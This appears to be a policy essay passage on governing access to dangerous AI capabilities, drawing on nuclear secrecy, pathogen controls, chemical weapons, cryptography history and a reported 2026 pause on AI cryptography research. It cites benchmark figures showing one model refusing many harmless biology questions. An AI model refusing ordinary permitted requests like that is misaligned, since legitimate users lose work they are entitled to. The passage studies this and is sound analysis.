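American law withholds nuclear knowledge as well as bombs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Officials normally have to decide to classify information, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified as soon as it exists. This applies even to a bomb design that a physicist works out at home without seeing a government file. In 1954 Congress let industry use some of this knowledge for nuclear power and told officials to release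 data once they could do so without undue risk.

Scientists had kept such secrets voluntarily before any law required it. In 1940 physicists in America, encouraged by Leo Szilard, withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. The secrecy helped because German scientists, as Mark and Scher recount, got a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

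The born-secret rule faced its main test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. On 9 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from disclosing any restricted data in the article, and he issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month. He feared that a mistake could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*). The magazine argued that publication would cause no immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

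While the case was on appeal, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

*Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter to the editor from Western Washington University, points out that nobody seems to have built a bomb because of the article. This doesn't show that such information is harmless, because anyone who read the article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Mark and Scher think Congress could create similar secrecy rules for AI research, but they expect these to be much harder to enforce because people can develop and share AI on personal computers. Courts might also refuse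 to silence researchers over a danger that was still speculative.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts states rather than citizens, but it is a rare attempt to compensate those who go without a weapon that others keep. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV of the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

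Most states have refrained from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Many NPT members think the nuclear states have not kept their part of the bargain. The nuclear states reply that they have cut their arsenals and stopped testing, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The number of warheads worldwide did fall, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now. But most of the states without nuclear weapons complain that the arsenals are still too large and that the nuclear states are modernising them. Kimball (2026) says in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear states can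 credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, which left them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty. A dispute over Iran was a major reason, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. Negotiators had already weakened the draft to win agreement. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), they dropped or softened the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not give the nuclear states a right to keep their weapons indefinitely.

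The design of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it more likely that the nuclear states would keep their weapons. Inspectors can count the uranium in a Japanese reactor, but nobody verifies whether the nuclear states are negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and the article sets no deadline. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let it lapse. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely and lost that leverage. A government that asks citizens to wait for an AI capability should therefore make a promise that has a fixed deadline and that citizens can check, and the restriction should end if the government breaks that promise.

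### Pathogens and the approved insider

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud in how he ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 by controlling transfers of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as "select agents", and extended the rules to possession in 2002.

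The US rules for research on dangerous pathogens and toxins are a close precedent for vetted AI access. A laboratory must register with the federal government, describe its work, keep records of access and admit inspectors. The FBI checks everyone who will handle the pathogens or toxins, including government scientists. The public benefits from the vaccines and treatments that the research produces, and scientists can seek approval through a published process.

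M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues reported in 2010 that American research on anthrax and Ebola produced between a half and a fifth as many papers per dollar after the rules on these pathogens tightened. However, more scientists entered the field, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. Government funding for biodefence had also grown enormously, which may explain some of both results.

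The best-known failure appears to have been caused by an insider. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

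The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores shared genetic markers with those in a flask that Ivins looked after, which was consistent with the FBI's account but did not prove it. The committee did not assess the FBI's other evidence or whether Ivins was guilty.

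The spores used in the 2001 anthrax attacks belonged to a strain that investigators traced to a limited number of laboratories, so someone with approved access probably used them or failed to protect them, even if the FBI was wrong to name the Army scientist Bruce Ivins as the attacker. The FBI began checking individuals who sought access to select agents only after the attacks, but the Army had given Ivins a security clearance. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later judged that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him if the Army had known about it. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to keep assessing staff after approving them.

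Ordinary stocktaking would not have caught the theft, because a thief can take an amount too small to see from a flask and grow more. A developer can monitor a hosted AI model more closely by recording every request, but the records restrain officials only if someone outside their agency reads them. An insider who steals the model itself can still use the copy unseen.

Controlling samples also becomes less effective as people find other ways to make a pathogen. Canadian scientists reported in 2018 that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post, which a rule covering only virus samples would not have restricted.

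### Weapons that states gave up

Most governments have banned chemical weapons for themselves as well as for their citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, stockpile or use them. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. One chemical used to make mustard gas, for example, also goes into ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protective research, if the type and quantity fit the purpose. Governments could treat some AI capabilities in the same way. They could allow toxicologists to use a model to study poisons but forbid everyone, including the army, from using it to develop a nerve agent for attack.

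The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every government from using chemical weapons. International investigators found that Syria used them after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. The convention also allows police to use tear gas on crowds at home, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

States may have accepted the ban on chemical weapons partly because the weapons were not very useful to them. Wind can blow gas back onto the troops who release it, and masks protect well-equipped opponents. Governments are much less likely to give up AI that breaks into computers. But where officials have no good use for a capability, such as designing a more contagious virus for an attack, they have no reason to exempt themselves from a ban on it.

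### How AI differs from a weapon

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | Almost none | Medical and agricultural research | Most kinds of office work and study |
| Making another | Needs rare material and large factories | Needs a sample and laboratory skills | Copying the file is easy, but running it may need many chips |
| Watching how people use it | Inspectors can monitor material, and sensors can detect most tests | Hard once a sample leaves the laboratory | Easy on the developer's machines, nearly impossible after an open release |

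A government can withhold a weapon completely without depriving honest people of much, because a weapon has a narrow use. A general-purpose model has many uses, so the government has to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The nuclear treaty draws this line by banning bombs and permitting reactors, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. Software security presents the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers both start by searching for flaws.

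Controls on nuclear material don't transfer well to AI models, which are easy to copy. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, but the scarcity of nuclear material has helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. Controlling them can limit how many copies of a model an attacker runs, which would hinder mass surveillance or a large hacking campaign. It does much less to stop someone who needs only one working exploit and can rent a computer. Since open-weight models can catch up with restricted ones within months, officials should review a restriction every few months.

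AI is easier to control than a weapon in one respect. A gun maker can't switch off a gun that someone misuses, but the developer of a hosted model can refuse one request and still answer the next. Governments therefore have less excuse for withholding the whole model.

Officials can also use AI far more often than weapons such as nuclear warheads. On an ordinary working day, a frontier model can help a minister draft a misleading budget, search a critic's tax returns or decide which voters to visit. The rules that bind officials have to cover these everyday uses as well as rare emergencies.

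## Comparing the case with state secrets and cryptography

Officials who keep an AI capability to themselves also tend to hide details such as how well it works, how often they use it and what it has found. Citizens then have to judge the arrangement without those details. Intelligence agencies raise the same problem, and cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a good place to study it because so much of what the agencies once hid is now public.

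### When a democracy may keep secrets

The political scientist Dennis Thompson set out the dilemma in a 1999 essay, "Democratic Secrecy". Some policies fail if everyone knows about them, but voters can't hold officials to account for policies they have never heard of. Thompson's solution is to separate a secret from the decision to keep it. A town can debate in public whether its police should use unmarked cars, and on what conditions, without publishing the number plates. The details may stay secret as long as citizens or their representatives can openly discuss whether to have that kind of secret, and can change their minds.

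Under this rule, a government could keep secret how its model breaks into phones, but it could not conceal that the model exists. It could announce the model, name the law that permits this use, and report how often it uses the model.

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a secret "deep" if people don't suspect there is anything to know, and "shallow" if they have some idea of what they are missing. The American government's classified threshold for AI models is a shallow secret, so people can at least ask Congress to look into it.

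Immanuel Kant proposed an easier test, under which a policy is unjust if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this might leave room for actual secrecy, since the test is hypothetical and applies only to the principle. But an official can carry out a hypothetical test alone and will usually pass it, whereas Thompson wants the discussion to actually take place.

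Officials more often defend secrets as necessary. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone cannot give them the authority to keep secrets, because each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard for secrecy. The British government, for instance, vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war under a power meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner observed that the most significant meetings would always count as exceptional. Officials could also call each new AI model exceptional. Mokrosinska accepts that people may later be glad that officials broke the rules in an emergency, but thinks this gives no one permission in advance.

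Thompson also appeals to necessity and claims that the best reasons for secrecy come from the same democratic values as the reasons for openness. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds it unclear which values he means. One possibility is consent, since citizens might agree to some secrets if asked.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, distinguishes the authority to keep secrets from a right to privacy. A private club can tell outsiders that its minutes are none of their business, but a government can't say this to its citizens because it answers to them. It may have the authority to keep some secrets, but others can still demand to check how it uses that authority.

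### Whether overseers can see enough

Thompson's solution needs someone who can review the secrets. In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) doubts that lawmakers and judges can do this, because they lack the relevant information and can't tell how much harm disclosure would cause.

Sagar expects an independent panel to fail too. The panel would need inside knowledge of politics to tell whether a president was hiding a crime or keeping a delicate negotiation from a talkative member of Congress. Its members would also weigh the risks differently depending on how much they valued public debate. And because they would meet in private, citizens couldn't tell whether someone had gained control of the panel.

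In a review of the book, Aftergood (2014) replies that Sagar gives up too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. People probably appealed against the weakest decisions, so most secrets may be better justified than these. Still, even reviewers from the same branch of government disagreed at least partly with the agencies in most of these cases.

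Sagar's own remedy is to rely on leaks. He defends officials who break the law to reveal an abuse of power if they have clear evidence, disclose no more than they need to, and don't put the public at disproportionate risk. He thinks they should normally give their names. He calls this remedy "bitter medicine" because the public can't always tell which leaks are reliable. Leaks would be an even weaker check in an agency that had replaced most of its analysts with AI, because few people would be left to leak anything.

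### How American oversight has performed

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the American intelligence agencies. It found that over 30 years three telegraph companies had given copies of millions of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, and to its predecessors. No court had approved this, and the companies had cooperated informally after officials assured them that they would not be prosecuted. Church said of the NSA's technology, "That capability at any time could be turned around on the American people."

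Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. This doesn't prove that it approved the rest without scrutiny, because officials can rewrite or withdraw a weak application. In 2013 its presiding judge reported that the court had prompted substantial changes to roughly a quarter of applications over three months.

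The surveillance court did less well with the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long. It approved the programme in 2006 but published no full legal explanation until 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had leaked one of its orders. It did catch some violations. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had been checking 17,835 phone numbers against new records every day, although only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The practice had gone on for more than two years before government lawyers reported it.

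Members of Congress who knew about the programme could do little in public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but couldn't say so without revealing a secret.

After Snowden's leak, the NSA's director credited the telephone programme and one other with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified files, reported on the telephone programme in January 2014. It found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway. Yet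 analysts could search for people up to three contacts away from a suspect. If everyone had 100 contacts, one suspect could lead to more than a million people.

The board voted three to two that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Later in 2014 the same board found that a different surveillance programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, was valuable and largely lawful, so its members were not simply hostile to secrets. An overseer with full access and some independence could evidently test an agency's claims, but this one did so only after a leak made the subject public. The board was also easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its members, which left it without a quorum.

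### What the agencies did with codes

Anyone with enough skill can try to break a published cipher, so outsiders can test an agency's claims about codes without seeing its files. In the 1970s the American government wanted a standard cipher for businesses and its own unclassified data. IBM designed one with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen the tables that scramble the data, so many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

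The tables turned out to be unusually good. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter the encrypted result. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept quiet because the NSA feared that publication would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers.

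According to the NSA's own declassified history, the agency helped to strengthen the tables but wanted to cut IBM's key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. A shorter key is weaker because an attacker can always try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

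| Key length | Time to try every key at that speed |
|---|---|
| 48 bits | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |

The NSA protected the public from a clever attack that others might discover, but did not protect it from an expensive one that a well-funded intelligence agency could use first.

British intelligence kept a useful invention from the public altogether. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate securely. Public-key cryptography lets anyone lock a message with a published key, while only the owner of the matching private key can open it. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, showed that this was possible, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. Meanwhile, American researchers announced the idea in 1976 and in 1977 reinvented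 Cocks's method, which later protected much of the world's online shopping and banking. Secrecy gave Britain a lead of only a few years, but if nobody else had had the idea, the public would not have known that the technology existed.

### Trying to control encryption in the open

In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authorisation. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The cipher was classified, so buyers had to trust the NSA's assurance that it was secure. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could take about 42 minutes on average to forge the data that identified their chip, and so keep the encryption while locking out the police. Few people bought the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

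American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. Web browsers came in two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student used spare computers to break a 40-bit key in eight days. The rules did not stop foreign companies from selling stronger products.

In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, examined the government's case for restricting encryption. It concluded that widespread encryption would do more good than harm, and that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. These conclusions are a useful answer to officials who say critics would agree with them if they could see the secret evidence.

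The government lifted most of the export controls in January 2000, but some of the weakened ciphers stayed in web software for another 15 years. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including the NSA's website, into using them.

A court case added to the pressure for change. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a trial judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled, by two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. However, the appeals court withdrew this ruling so that more judges could hear the case,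 and the government then changed the rules. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore gives AI researchers a strong argument against a similar licence, but not a binding precedent.

### A standard with a suspected back door

The NSA's reputation suffered most from Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the agency promoted and that NIST, the American standards agency, approved in 2006. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers for its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG generates them using two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It multiplies each point by a secret number *s*, uses *sP* to make its next secret number, and outputs most of *sQ* as its random number.

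The danger is that someone may know a number *d* for which

*P* = *dQ*

Anyone who knows *d* can multiply *sQ* by it to get *sP*, and can then predict everything the generator will produce. The output leaves out 16 bits of *sQ*, but an attacker needs only about 65,000 guesses to fill them in. Whoever chose the two points could have known *d* from the start.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own. This would have let the intruders read customers' encrypted traffic by exploiting the same weakness the NSA was suspected of planting.

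The agency had therefore improved one standard and apparently sabotaged another, while giving much the same assurances about both. Outsiders could tell the difference only by studying the designs, which they can't do with an AI model that stays inside an agency.

### Software flaws kept for spying

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software can tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. In the United States, a board from about ten departments and agencies decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage the flaw could do and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision at least once a year.

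This is close to what Thompson recommends, because the government published the rules in 2017 and keeps only the flaws secret. But the NSA provides the board's secretariat, even though it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Agreements with contractors and foreign governments can also prevent disclosure.

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. Makers had already fixed some of the others. The figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency had used the disclosed ones before reporting them. An agency that disclosed 950 of 1,000 flaws could still be keeping one secret that affects every hospital. The government's first public count, for 2023, included 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws it kept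 secret.

EternalBlue shows how badly keeping a software flaw secret can go wrong. This NSA program exploited a flaw in Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded money.

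WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NSA's review could not protect users once someone had taken the tool. Microsoft had released a repair 59 days earlier, so the NSA was not solely responsible, but users would have had years to install one if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

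Governments have a respectable argument for keeping some flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders would find only 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. An agency that disclosed the rest would lose intelligence and protect few people. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in the same year that others rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws annually. If these rates stayed constant, outsiders would find about 25% of the flaws within five years on the RAND estimate, and between 56% and 67% on the other.

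Both estimates predate AI models that can search for flaws. When dozens of companies can run a model like Mythos over the same software, they will probably find an agency's secret flaws much sooner, and so will attackers with a good open-weight model. An agency might have less reason to keep a flaw secret for a month now than it had to keep one secret for a year in 2016.

### A worse version for the public

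The American military built GPS but gave civilians a deliberately less accurate signal so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, the official standard promised civilians a position accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. The policy resembles giving citizens an AI model with its strongest cyber capabilities removed.

President Clinton ended the policy on the night of 1 May 2000. At a monitoring station in Kentucky, 95% of that day's readings had fallen within 45 metres of the true position. Two days later, 95% fell within 6.3 metres.

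The reasons for adding errors to the civilian GPS signal no longer held. The Coast Guard and private companies broadcast corrections that removed most of the error, and an enemy could use them too. The military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region without degrading it elsewhere. Civilian industries wanted better accuracy, Russia had its own navigation satellites, and Europe was planning some. During the Gulf War, the military had even turned the errors off because many American soldiers had only civilian receivers.

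The public always knew that the US government was adding errors to the civilian GPS signal. In 1996 the government promised to end the errors within ten years, with yearly reviews from 2000, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add them. This case shows that a security restriction can end on time when people can see it, measure the harm it does and point to a substitute.

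### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026 AI companies began to find weaknesses in encryption that might once have stayed inside the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the research, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

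The request became public only in December. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, demand a first look at significant findings, and limit customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

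On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency calling the new discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The agency added that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials said there was no immediate threat.

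Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, were not publishing their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from developing new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

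That view came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure, because people need time to assess a weakness and protect themselves. But she opposes slowing discovery, because people learn which ciphers to trust by trying to break them, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the history of public-key cryptography supports her point that discoveries may spread.

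Delaying publication of the details is easier to defend than stopping the research. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break a cipher that people use, so experts need time to work out what it means. Replacing encryption is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and a small clinic will probably take longer.

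The best argument for pausing the research itself is that a spy can't steal a discovery nobody has made. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thinks the government is right to decide how such work proceeds. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If that gap applies to cryptography, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and a codebreaker, unlike a bomb-maker, needs only the method and enough computers.

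| Earlier episode | What resembles 2026 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's secret attack, 1974 | A company kept a codebreaking method quiet at the NSA's request | IBM did not stop its research, and the public got no warning |
| GCHQ's invention, 1973 | Others may soon make the same discovery | GCHQ hid a useful tool, not a weakness |
| Export controls, 1990s | The government wants to limit who can work with powerful cryptography | The rules were public, so people could challenge them |
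| EternalBlue, 2017 | The government knows of weaknesses in systems that everyone uses | The NSA has warned the public before any known attack |

The handling of the findings most resembles the handling of IBM's secret. In both cases a company and the NSA withheld a method of attack while strengthening the public's defences against it. The government did better this time because it told people that a problem exists and how to protect themselves. But the new secret will probably not last nearly as long. IBM's attack stayed out of the published literature for about 16 years, while a rival laboratory might match the 2026 findings in months.

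DES is also a reason to be wary of the NSA's motives. The agency wanted Americans to have a cipher that others couldn't break easily, but it also wanted a key short enough to find by trying every possibility. It may now want everyone to move to better encryption and still hope to read the messages of anyone slow to switch. Someone outside the NSA with access to the findings would have to check whether the agency was using them to read those messages.

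The pause and the proposed rules are harder to defend than the secrecy about the findings. They look more like the licensing scheme that Bernstein fought, except that he could read the regulations. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime", though he considers the agency's approach smart. The administration has rejected or pulled back some of those models. By Thompson's standard, the government could keep the weaknesses secret but should have announced that it had asked companies to stop looking for them. A cryptographer who wanted to challenge that request in court would not have known about it until December.

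## Setting the terms: authority, vetting, oversight and expiry

When a restriction begins with a private request, as the pause in cryptography research did, it is hard to tell who is responsible for it or when it will end. Whoever designs a restriction can settle these questions in advance, starting with who authorises it.

### Who authorises the restriction

A statute has the strongest claim to legitimacy because elected representatives debate it in public, courts can enforce its limits, and no single official can rewrite it. But legislatures are slow, and many of their members know little about AI. An executive order can take effect on the day a president signs it and can draw on secret intelligence, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. A company knows its own models best and can act within hours, but it is unelected and can't bind its rivals.

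In the United States, courts may require a statute before an agency can restrict frontier models. Mark and Scher cite the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general.

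President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher think the act is meant to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. Nobody tested this in court before President Trump revoked the order. Export control law gives the government a narrower power, which it used in June 2026.

Even with a new statute, the ordinary process for making regulations might be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time an agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. By then an open-weight model might well have caught up, so a rule on a cyber capability could be out of date before it took effect.

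Congress can exempt an agency from some of these steps. It could pass a statute that sets the purposes of a restriction, the right of appeal and the maximum duration, and let an agency apply these terms to particular capabilities within days.

### Who sets the criteria

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to decide who may use which systems. Developers can sort their own models into tiers, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent public bodies such as national AI safety institutes publish the criteria and certify each system's tier.

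Their lowest tier, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. The middle tier is for research and business, and its identity checks become stricter as systems become more capable. The top tier contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, for vetted purposes, and every use is recorded. The certifying body assesses each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and places the system in the highest tier that any of these indicates.

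This would be simple to administer, but it would restrict whole systems, including their harmless uses. An independent body would do better to apply the procedure to each dangerous capability separately.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, do something like this for biology by sorting questions instead of models:

- The most dangerous questions include how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get past the checks on DNA orders. Models should refuse these for everyone except a few specially vetted people who test the safeguards.
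- Dual-use questions, such as how to engineer viruses in general, should be open to verified researchers whose institutions supervise them.
- Models should answer everyone's questions about ordinary biology, as well as general questions about risky topics.

Unlike most restrictions on AI, the first rule would protect the public without giving the state any power that citizens lack, if it also applied to officials.

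Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models with 398 questions from the two restricted groups and 144 from the open one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The harmless questions Sonnet refused were mostly about sensitive topics, so a typical biologist would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

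Repeat tests in July showed that the criteria a developer applies in practice can change without a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of restricted questions, up from 45.5% in May, with almost no change in its answers to harmless questions. GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. A regulator that approved a developer's criteria only once would have missed both changes. One developer's strictness also achieves little if another developer's model answers the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the restricted questions, though the study did not check whether its answers were accurate.

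Publishing the criteria lets honest applicants see what they need and lets a court check whether officials followed them. It also helps attackers fake an application. Marshall and colleagues found a reasonable compromise when they published their categories but didn't name the one dangerous topic that nearly every model failed to block. An access scheme could similarly publish its requirements but keep secret how it detects forged documents.

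### Who vets, and how many honest people they refuse

Developers can see how applicants have used their models before, and governments can check criminal records and intelligence files. An independent body has less information but less reason to favour customers or political allies. All three face the problem that nearly every applicant is harmless.

Suppose a million people apply and ten of them are malicious. Vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops nine malicious applicants, admits one and refuses about 50,000 harmless people. Only about one in 5,600 refused applicants is malicious, so employers and other developers should not hold a refusal against anyone.

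The check may still be worthwhile. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,000 on average, honest people lose $100 million in total. The benefits exceed that if each of the nine attackers would have done more than about $11 million of damage and none of them can find a substitute.

Three changes could greatly reduce the number of honest people who lose access. The figures in this table are also invented:

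| Arrangement | Malicious people left with access | Harmless people without access |
|---|---|---|
| The check alone | 1 | 50,000 |
| The check, plus appeals by everyone refused | 1.9 | 5,000 |
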